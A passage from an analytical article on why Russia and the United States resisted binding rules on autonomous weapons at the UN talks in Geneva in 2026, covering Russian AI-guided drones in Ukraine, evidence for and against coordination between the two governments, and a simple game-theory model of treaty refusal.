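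Russia seems to care more about consensus than about meeting in Geneva. In October 2025 Vorontsov told the Assembly's disarmament committee that the GGE was the best forum, but he did not object to discussing military AI in the UN Disarmament Commission, which meets in New York and works by consensus. In the same speech he welcomed a new UN body on information security that will decide political and procedural matters by consensus, and praised its arrangements for letting states regulate the involvement of non-governmental organisations. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reported from the Review Conference in November that observers' rights had become an issue in the CCW too.

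Vorontsov wanted the new body to discuss legally binding agreements on information security, so Russia does not object on principle to new international law about technology. It has not always insisted on consensus either. In 2019 it sponsored General Assembly resolution 74/247, which started work on a UN cybercrime treaty, and the Assembly adopted it by 79 votes to 60 over Western opposition. Russia was willing to hold a vote when it expected to win, which makes it more likely that Russia defends the CCW mainly because it can block decisions there, although no Russian official has given that as the reason.

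### How jamming rewards autonomy

The war in Ukraine has given Russia a practical reason to want drones that can find their own targets, because jamming often cuts drones off from their pilots. An ordinary attack drone sends video to its pilot by radio and receives steering commands. A jammer transmits noise on the frequency that carries the commands. In open air, the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot is ten kilometres from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is one kilometre away, the noise reaches the drone 100 times as strong as the commands. The interference gets worse as the drone approaches a defended target, so the pilot often loses control in the last seconds, when steering matters most. Other jammers drown out or imitate satellite signals, so the drone can no longer determine its position.

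Engineers have several ways around this, and most of them leave the choice of target to a person:

- **Visual navigation.** Software compares the view from an ordinary camera with stored images of the terrain. The technique is old: Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (2026), a Ukrainian study of Russian long-range weapons, notes that American Tomahawk missiles used a version of it in the 1980s.
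- **Terminal guidance.** The pilot picks out a vehicle on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it if the link fails.
- **Fibre-optic cable.** The drone unspools a cable as it flies, and the pilot's commands travel through it instead of by radio.
- **Onboard target recognition.** Software that engineers have trained on images of tanks or fuel containers finds one by itself, and the drone needs no link at all.

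Besides resisting jammers, onboard recognition lets a drone fly without transmitting, which makes it harder to detect. For this reason, Zakharchenko (2026) warned in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that the new drones might escape Ukraine's early warning. Onboard recognition also lets an army launch more drones than it has pilots.

But jamming does not force an army to give up human control. Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, describes how a cable lets Russian pilots steer a drone and call off an attack even under heavy jamming. He also describes pilots using these drones to hunt civilians, so human control does not guarantee lawful use. By his figures, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025.

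### What have Russian drones done by themselves?

The best-documented case is the Molniya, a small winged drone of the type that killed three people at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station in July. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts found cameras but no antennas in the wreckage of that drone and others. The drone that killed the three people had flown in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

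The drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but it is available through resellers, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). The minicomputer was not encrypted, so the experts could see the terrain images that kept the drones on course. They also examined the code, which they said showed which kinds of targets the Russians had trained it to recognize and attack.

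The missing antenna shows that nobody could steer or recall the drone after launch, but it does not show that software chose the target, since a cruise missile flying to fixed coordinates does not need an antenna either. The code is better evidence that software made the choice, but the public depends on Ukrainian officials for an account of it. New York Times reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. NTB's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) rightly reports only that Ukrainian investigators believe they can prove that AI chooses the final target.

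The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) also reports that operators had directed the drone towards a specific place, so a person still made much of the decision. This is a borderline case under the distinction In den Bosch drew in Geneva. If the station was the target, the operator selected it and the software only chose where to hit it. If the operator sent the drone to find any propane tank in the area, the software selected the target.

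The drone never reached the tanks, which may have been its target. It hit a wall and exploded, spraying the area with fragments, according to CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026). The attack therefore does not support Russia's claim that autonomy makes weapons more precise.

The table sets out how much autonomy the published evidence supports.

| What the software does | Who chooses the target? | Evidence of Russian use |
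|---|---|---|
| Navigates by camera | A person, before launch | Molfar and AIN report it in both drones and missiles |
| Follows a target after the link fails | The pilot, during the flight | Strong: Meduza describes this as the only large-scale use of machine vision until now |
| Picks an object at a place programmed in advance | A person chooses the place, software the object | Fairly strong: wreckage and code that Ukrainian experts examined |
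| Searches an area and picks a target there | Software | Weaker: statements by Ukrainian intelligence and officials |

Reports of Russian weapons that can search for and choose targets are becoming more frequent. According to Molfar and AIN, Ukrainian intelligence has described drones and cruise missiles with this ability. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reports that drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December. She relies on the same Ukrainian research, so her report is not independent confirmation, and "autonomous guidance" may mean only that the drones navigated by themselves.

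Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelensky, went further in September. He said that Russia had overtaken Ukraine in putting neural networks on drones, naming the Molniya and the V2U, and that the Russian systems could recognize a soldier by his weapon. *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet RT, repeated his remarks with approval, and its headline quotes an expert saying that Russia has long used such technology. Ukrainian officials have an interest in alarming their allies and RT in impressing its readers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If Beskrestnov is right, the problem the ICRC raised about weapons that target people is no longer hypothetical, because a system that recognizes soldiers by their weapons could also target a police officer carrying a rifle or a wounded soldier still holding one.

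In November, the Reuters report *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026) said, more cautiously, that armies had already used "semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Even so, the Molniya is hard to reconcile with Russia's 2018 statement that no autonomous weapons were in operation, unless one adopts the Russian definition, which excludes munitions however autonomous their software is.

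### Ukraine faces the same jamming

Ukraine has the same reasons to develop these weapons and is doing so. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently, according to Meduza. No deaths have been reported from those tests. Beskrestnov said that Ukraine was not yet using such technology on a large scale. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* presents Ukraine's work as a response to Russia and discusses how a country at war should balance survival and ethics. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, describes the war as driving a wider race.

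Jamming alone probably does not explain Russia's diplomacy, because Ukraine faces it too and does not seem to have resisted new rules as strongly. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the seven countries that led the push at the Review Conference for a treaty within a year. Ukraine was not among them, but accounts of the closed sessions blame Russia and the United States for weakening the result, not Ukraine. The comparison is imperfect, because Ukraine depends on European governments that favour binding rules and had little need to object to anything that Russia was certain to block.

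The war gives Russia a good reason to oppose a requirement that a person be able to intervene until the moment of a strike, but a weaker reason to oppose every binding text. Even the Chair's draft of September 2026 did not require a radio link, so a state that wanted only to defeat jammers could have accepted it. Russia may want more than that, such as the freedom to use these drones without keeping records or explaining its choice of targets.

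### Distrust of the West and great-power status

The East Asia Institute, a South Korean think tank, offered a different explanation on 27 September 2026, which the Chinese news site ifeng summarizes in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026). The institute attributed the events in Geneva to the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight of AI and Russia's distrust of Western-led multilateral norms. It added that the two countries have a similar position in arms control because both are nuclear powers with permanent seats on the Security Council.

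Russian officials have expressed this distrust themselves. In 2017 Vladimir Yermakov, who led the Russian delegation, complained that the definition in the treaty banning cluster munitions was tailored to states trying to preserve a one-sided military advantage. A group of governments had negotiated that treaty outside the CCW. In 2018 Russia warned against sorting autonomous weapons into good and bad ones to suit a particular group of states, and it expressed the same suspicion in its June 2026 paper on military AI.

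Vorontsov made a similar complaint about the summits on responsible military AI. He said that their organisers were developing standards "within a narrow circle" and would then ask everyone else to approve them. GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* confirms that, because of the invasion of Ukraine, neither the Dutch hosts of the 2023 summit nor the hosts of the 2024 summit in Seoul invited Russia. But Russia brought that exclusion on itself, and it had opposed new rules for at least five years by then.

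The explanation that Moscow distrusts the West also fits poorly with which countries are on each side. Brazil, Mexico, Panama and Pakistan all want binding rules, while the United States, the most powerful Western state, does not. Russian diplomats may sincerely see the campaign for a treaty as a Western project, but the votes in New York show that most of the world supports it.

The argument about status is weaker. France is also a nuclear power with a permanent seat on the Security Council, yet in 2025 it was among the 42 states ready to negotiate, so status alone cannot explain opposition to a treaty. Panama has the same veto in the CCW as Russia, so the veto is not a great-power privilege, although a large state can use it more easily because it has less to fear from annoying others. Russia presents consensus as a guarantee of equality between states, and its conduct is consistent both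 with that and with a wish to protect its own influence.

### Who decides in Moscow?

Almost nothing is public about how the Russian government reaches its position. Diplomats deliver the statements, but outsiders do not know how much the Defence Ministry, the arms industry or the Kremlin contributes to them, or whether anyone in the government has argued for a different policy. Russia has published no assessment of what its armed forces would lose under a treaty.

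In the last hours of the Review Conference, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the head of its delegation reportedly insisted that Moscow had not authorised the delegation to agree to negotiations of any kind. Løvold works for Lex International, which favours a treaty, and he was reporting what delegates said in the corridors. Some of them suspected a "two-level game", in which a negotiator cites orders from home to extract concessions.

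The delegation may have had no room to move because officials in Moscow had ruled out negotiations before the conference began, or it may have had more freedom than it admitted. Its claim to have no room worked equally well either way, because other governments kept weakening their proposal through the night. Neither possibility explains why Moscow objected to the word. The war, distrust of the West and the wish to keep a veto are all plausible motives, but it is conjecture which of them mattered most to the people who wrote the instructions.

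## Did the two governments act together, or only in parallel?

The US and Russian delegations pressed for weaker wording in the same meetings, but nothing public shows that their governments had agreed on a plan. In November 2026 they argued openly over the rules of the Review Conference. Earlier, on 28 September, the Israeli news site ynet had called Washington and Moscow a "surprising alliance" in a Hebrew headline, which is probably too strong. The article retold the Washington Post's account of the closed session on 4 September and described the two powers as cooperating to strike safeguards from a draft treaty, but the text was not a draft treaty.

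Other outlets also grouped the two countries together. NV, relaying the Post, attributed the deletions to "U.S. and Russian representatives", which could mean that the two delegations worked together or that each objected separately to the same clauses. ynet and Defense News illustrated their stories with pictures of Presidents Trump and Putin. The presidents had met in Alaska in August 2025, so their governments had a channel for making a deal, but nothing published so far connects that meeting to what happened in Geneva.

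Analysts have mostly described separate motives. The East Asia Institute's paper of 27 September has "US–Russian cooperation" in its title, as reported by ifeng, but the institute attributes different motives to the two governments, so they could have reached the same position without cooperating. Another analysis, which ifeng relays without naming its author, suggests that both governments want to write the rules for AI weapons themselves rather than leave them to the UN. Sharing that aim would not require a pact either, since each would presumably like to keep the other from writing the rules.

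Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, took a gloomier view. It repeated the Post's story under a headline in which the military commentator Igor Korotchenko blamed the international situation for leaving humanity defenceless against AI. This was closer to a complaint about rivalry than a report of an alliance.

### What would show coordination?

No joint statement or proposal on autonomous weapons by the United States and Russia is public, although governments coordinate constantly at the UN and usually do so openly. In September, Brazil spoke for 47 states in a statement coordinated with Norway and Ireland, and Algeria spoke for the African parties to the CCW, according to the UN transcript of the committee that prepared the Review Conference. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore submitted a joint paper on the options for November. The United States submitted draft articles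 with six partners in 2023.

That is weak evidence, because the United States would have had good reason to hide a partnership with Russia during the war in Ukraine. The table therefore includes signs that would be harder to hide.

| Sign of coordination | What the public record contains |
|---|---|
| A joint proposal or statement | None |
| Meetings beforehand | None reported between the two on this subject; Washington lobbied at least six governments, which remain unnamed |
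| The same objections for the same reasons | Both asked to delete some of the same wording on 2 September, mostly for different reasons |
| One side giving something up to help the other | None visible |
| Joint work in private | The Post's sources describe both delegations revising the text on 4 September, but not who proposed which change |

The best evidence against a prior arrangement is from the afternoon of 3 September, when the Russian delegate asked for the phrase "regardless of the technology used" to be restored and did not remember hearing the American objection to it. Two delegations with a common plan would probably have discussed the phrase, because it was so close to their main argument, which was that existing law is enough.

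The two delegations may, however, have worked together for a few hours on a few paragraphs in Friday's closed session. Delegates who spend a day revising a text talk in the corridors, and a chair who needs consensus has good reason to bring the objectors together. If an American lawyer proposed a cut and a Russian delegate supported it, a small delegation could reasonably have taken them for allies. Delegates often help each other this way in negotiations, and they don't need approval from their capitals to do so.

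By the following week the two delegations were asking for different things, though both wanted to stay in the CCW. The American delegate wanted a mandate of several years, with more sessions, subgroups of legal and technical experts, and voluntary exchanges about how states apply the law. The delegate spoke of the detailed work needed "to develop an instrument". The Russian delegate wanted the GGE to "remain a forum for discussions", a role that would not require it to produce a document.

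Reports of actual consultations tend to mention a meeting, the participants and a subject, but no published account gives those details for Washington and Moscow. CoinGeek's *China Russia collaborate to explore safe military use of AI* gives all three for China and Russia. It relays a South China Morning Post story that negotiators from the two countries met, compared assessments of military AI and pledged to follow the GGE's guidelines. The source is second-hand and undated, so it proves little about China and Russia, but it is more specific than anything published about Washington and Moscow.

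### How rivals can refuse the same treaty separately

A simple model shows why two governments can take the same position without speaking to each other. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a state assigns these values to three outcomes:

- 3 if it and its rival both restrain their autonomous weapons;
- 2 if neither does;
- 1 if it restrains its own weapons and the rival does not.

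The state is deciding whether to join a treaty that it would obey. It believes the rival will also obey with probability *p*. Joining is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, and staying out is worth 2, so the state should join only if *p* is greater than one half.

If a government thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its rival will comply, the treaty is worth 2.4 and it joins. At 40 per cent, the treaty is worth 1.8 and it refuses. Two rivals who each put the chance at 40 per cent will both refuse, although each would prefer a treaty that both obeyed. An observer would see two governments blocking the same text, and the cause would be mutual distrust.

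American officials may be thinking of China as their rival, and Russian officials of NATO. Each government could then oppose a treaty without considering what the other would do.

Mark Tsagas, a lecturer in law at the University of East London, makes a similar argument about real governments. He says states fear that their own restraint would help less responsible enemies, according to Hayadan's *Fear of aiding the enemy is hindering international agreements*. Singapore's delegate raised a related problem in September, saying that a treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most capable of building and using these weapons stayed out.

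#### What verification could change

In this model, a government that wants a treaty should invest in verification, meaning ways to check whether others comply. If inspections raised *p* from 40 to 70 per cent, the United States and Russia would both accept the treaty instead of refusing it.

Faster detection would also help, even if it did not make cheating less likely. Suppose a state that catches its rival cheating can leave the treaty at once and return to mutual freedom, worth 2. If detection takes a fraction *d* of the treaty's lifetime, being cheated is worth 2 − *d* instead of 1, and the state should join if *p* exceeds *d*/(1 + *d*). That threshold is still one half if detection takes the whole lifetime, but it falls to one sixth if detection takes a fifth of the lifetime, so even a rather distrustful government should then join.

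The threshold rises if being cheated would be a disaster. A state that fears losing a war might assign a value of −5 to being the only one restrained. It would then need to be at least seven-eighths sure that its rival would comply, and few verification schemes could provide that much certainty.

Autonomous weapons are unusually hard to inspect. Inspectors can count missiles in their silos, but they would learn little about what drones' software does by counting the drones. They would probably need access to code, tests or records of past attacks, which armed forces guard closely.

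The deletion of "traceable" from the Geneva text is hard to reconcile with the view that fear of cheating explains both governments' behaviour. Weapons that keep records are easier to check, so a state worried about cheating should want its rivals' weapons to keep them. It might still object if it thought it would have to hand over its own records, but the September draft did not require that.

#### A state that expects to lead

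A state that expects to have the best autonomous weapons might value mutual freedom at 4 instead of 2, with the other payoffs unchanged. The treaty is worth at most 3 to that state, even if the rival is certain to comply. It therefore refuses at every value of *p*, and better verification would not change its decision.

A state that opposes the treaty because it expects to lead in autonomous weapons would change its position only if it doubted its lead or valued restraint more. Someone trying to persuade it could argue, for example, that the lead might not last or that armed groups might copy the weapons. Two rivals can each expect to lead, and although one of them must be wrong, both will oppose the treaty until they find out which.

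Some American writing takes this view. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, start from AI's potential to "significantly amplify a state's power". Hiebert quotes Defense Secretary Hegseth's preference for "maximum lethality, not tepid legality", and Hegseth's January memo treats military AI as a race the United States should win. A government that sees military AI this way may put little value on mutual restraint, even if others keep their promises.

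Russia fits this version less well. In its papers, it worries that leading countries will write the rules and use them against others, which suggests that it is not confident of leading. But Russia may also value a treaty that everyone obeys at less than 2 if it believes that other states would interpret the treaty to suit themselves. Verification would not help much either, because Russia would distrust the verifiers.

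Neither delegation mentioned verification in its statement on autonomous weapons to the preparatory committee. The American delegate came closest by describing voluntary exchanges of information as a "confidence building and transparency measure". If fear of cheating were the main obstacle, at least one of them would probably have said what inspections it would need. Their silence fits the second version somewhat better, although a government may also not mention verification because it thinks inspection is hopeless.

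The model applies only to treaties. The September text was not binding, so no state could have been the only one bound by it. Fear of cheating can explain why a government fought over that text only if the government expected it to become a treaty.

### The other sceptics

Other states also opposed strict rules, which is another reason to doubt that Washington and Moscow had a special arrangement. In September, Le Poidevin reported that Russia, India and Turkey were among the states that supported the American preference for guidelines over a treaty. In November, Le Poidevin named Israel, the United States and Russia among the military powers that opposed binding rules because they considered existing law sufficient.

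These governments' statements after the September session vary more than that grouping suggests. The table combines the preparatory committee's transcript with the same governments' earlier positions.

| Government | What it wanted next | Position on binding rules |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | A new mandate for discussions | Sees no convincing case for further restrictions |
| United States | Several years of detailed legal and technical work | Opposes a treaty; proposed a non-binding instrument in November |
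| India | More time for deliberation, and exchanges on how states apply the agreed elements | Prefers guidelines |
| Israel | Further "constructive discussion" | Reported as opposed |
| Türkiye | Further work under a new mandate | Opposed; does not want the elements to become the basis for a treaty |
| China | A mandate acceptable to everyone | Supports developing rules in the CCW; did not say whether they should bind |
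| Singapore | Open to suggestions, including more detailed technical work | Shares the aim, but not a premature treaty |

India did not need Washington or Moscow to supply its reasons. Its delegate said that states "inhabit different security realities" and that rules should not impede legitimate research or stigmatize a technology. India also warned against parallel sets of rules, which is similar to Russia's complaint about holding talks in New York. Israel stressed that the September report did not prejudge the nature of any future instrument.

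Türkiye opposed a treaty, but before the adoption its delegate called the elements a "significant achievement" and a "solid basis" for work under a future mandate, according to the United Nations transcript. That mandate was not supposed to lead to binding rules. Governments that wanted a treaty also called the elements a solid basis, so the phrase is weak evidence of what a government wants them to lead to.

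China kept its options open and let other states refuse strict rules. Its delegate told the preparatory committee that China "supports continuous development of rules for emerging technologies within the Convention" and hoped that the Review Conference would reach a "mutually acceptable mandate" through "consensus-based negotiations". Those negotiations were about the mandate, so the statement does not amount to support for a treaty. It does not amount to opposition either, and Le Poidevin did not list China among the opponents in either report. But China had backed several of the changes that weakened the September draft and had declined to endorse the A Coruña declaration, so it is not a strong supporter of strict rules.

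Some American allies stood between the two camps. Japan hoped the GGE could go on developing rules that might win consensus, and South Korea stressed the need to keep every major state in the process. Neither country demanded a treaty or ruled one out at that meeting.

Because of the consensus rule, these governments did not need to coordinate, and most could keep quiet and let another take the blame. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office argues that the CCW's practice has become "vulnerable to strategic exploitation" because a single state gains so much leverage by withholding agreement. Løvold (2026) quotes her in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty*, which describes how Russia used that leverage just before the Review Conference.

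### A quarrel over who may speak

The two governments began the Review Conference on opposite sides. The conference is the best available test of the "alliance" because they had to deal with both procedure and substance in the same week.

On 12 and 13 November, two annual CCW meetings on mines, booby-traps and explosive remnants of war ended without adopting their agendas. Russia had refused to agree to the agendas unless observers spoke only in a single segment at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner". It also wanted an assurance that the whole segment would stop if any state party complained of a breach.

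The demand applied to every observer organisation, but Løvold explains that its target was the European Union. The EU has attended CCW meetings as an observer since 1995 and has often used its speaking time to condemn Russia's war in Ukraine. Russia accused the EU of abusing its observer status to "politicise the discussion".

The United States objected to the Russian conditions, as did Panama. Ireland, which held the presidency of the EU's Council, called them "a prospective veto" over what observers say. Germany argued that letting one delegation end the segment would override the conference president, and Britain disliked the implication that observers had nothing to add.

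Russia went ahead anyway and blocked the Review Conference's agenda on Monday 16 November, Arete News reported. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and worked informally all week. Rauf did not blame Moscow alone. He said many delegations increasingly see the EU as a "disruptive actor" that condemns the war in Ukraine but says relatively little about Gaza or the attacks on Iran.

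The quarrel shows that the two governments were not following a common plan for the week. Washington needed a functioning conference to discuss its proposal for five more years of work on a non-binding instrument, while Moscow was willing to risk having no conference. But the quarrel was about the EU and Ukraine, on which the two were bound to differ, so it cannot show whether they cooperated on autonomous weapons after the talks closed to the public.

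### How a protocol became an "instrument"

Early in the week a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states would have accepted a one-year deadline, according to Løvold. The proposal then lost most of its force in stages.

| When | What the draft asked states to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
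| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law, with further rules "where appropriate" |
| Friday night | Agree on a protocol; later, an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that would presumably be a protocol; later still, the same without the presumption |
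| About 2:00 on Saturday | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold writes that the United States and Russia were both chipping away at the text, and that the majority made concessions to try to win over both. But he names only Russia as objecting, in the last hours, to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Rauf also says that the second phrase was dropped at Russia's insistence.

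This leaves the American position at 2:00 unclear, and the published accounts fit two explanations. The United States may have been ready to accept that version, which did not commit anyone to a treaty. In September it had also wanted to keep the two-tier approach, which combines prohibitions and regulations. Or it may have disliked the wording and stayed quiet because Russia was going to refuse it anyway, in which case it would have benefited from the Russian refusal without having arranged it.

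The result gives states 2027 and 2028 to work out an instrument. They did not decide whether it will be binding or what it will contain, and they can adopt it only by consensus. The word "elaborate" allows for a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly, in a cybercrime resolution sponsored by Russia, asked a committee to "elaborate" a convention, and the committee produced one. Moscow may have preferred the word because it does not commit states to a treaty.

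Each government keeps a veto over binding rules, and Løvold concludes from this that both got what they had sought. On other points both seem to have got less than they wanted, as one would expect when two governments share an objection but not a programme. Washington had asked for five years and a non-binding outcome, but it got two years, and whether the outcome will be binding was left open. Moscow had asked for a forum for discussion, but the group must now produce a document by a set date.

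### Why Russia received more of the blame

Most reports blamed Russia more than the United States. Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026), published a day before the deadline, named only Russia in its headline. Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) said the talks would continue until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations. *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report in The News International, described the outcome as "weakened by Russia's opposition", though it also listed the United States and Israel as opponents of binding rules. Advocacy groups complained of obstruction "largely by Russia", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

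Deen spread the blame more evenly, writing that the strongest resistance came mostly from both governments.

Russia deserved some of the blame because it blocked the agenda in public and held out longest over the final wording. But blame is an imperfect guide to who opposed what. A government that objects in open session attracts more attention than one that edits paragraphs in closed meetings, and the last to refuse attracts the most, even if others would have refused in its place. In addition, much of what is known about the closed meetings comes from campaigners and unnamed diplomats, many of whom wanted a treaty.

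Both governments were in a minority. Around 100 countries backed legally binding rules within a short timeframe, according to The News International. That is well above the 76 that supported negotiations in September, and probably includes governments open to binding rules but not campaigning for them. A diplomat from one of the countries in favour called the result "disappointing but could have been much worse".

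Julian Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, was more positive, telling reporters that diplomacy could still deliver results in a deeply divided world. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a significant achievement but said the glass could be seen as half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press.

Some supporters of a treaty now want to leave the CCW. Before the conference, Grete Herlofson of the Norwegian Red Cross urged Norway and other countries to prepare a parallel process, modeled on the one that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. South Africa, which also wants a negotiating mandate, warned in September that splitting the talks between several forums could deepen divisions. Rauf thinks the choice will depend on whether the work in 2027 and 2028 produces anything meaningful. Washington and Moscow therefore share a reason to let the Geneva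 talks make some progress, because if the talks stall completely, the majority may move to a forum where neither government has a veto.
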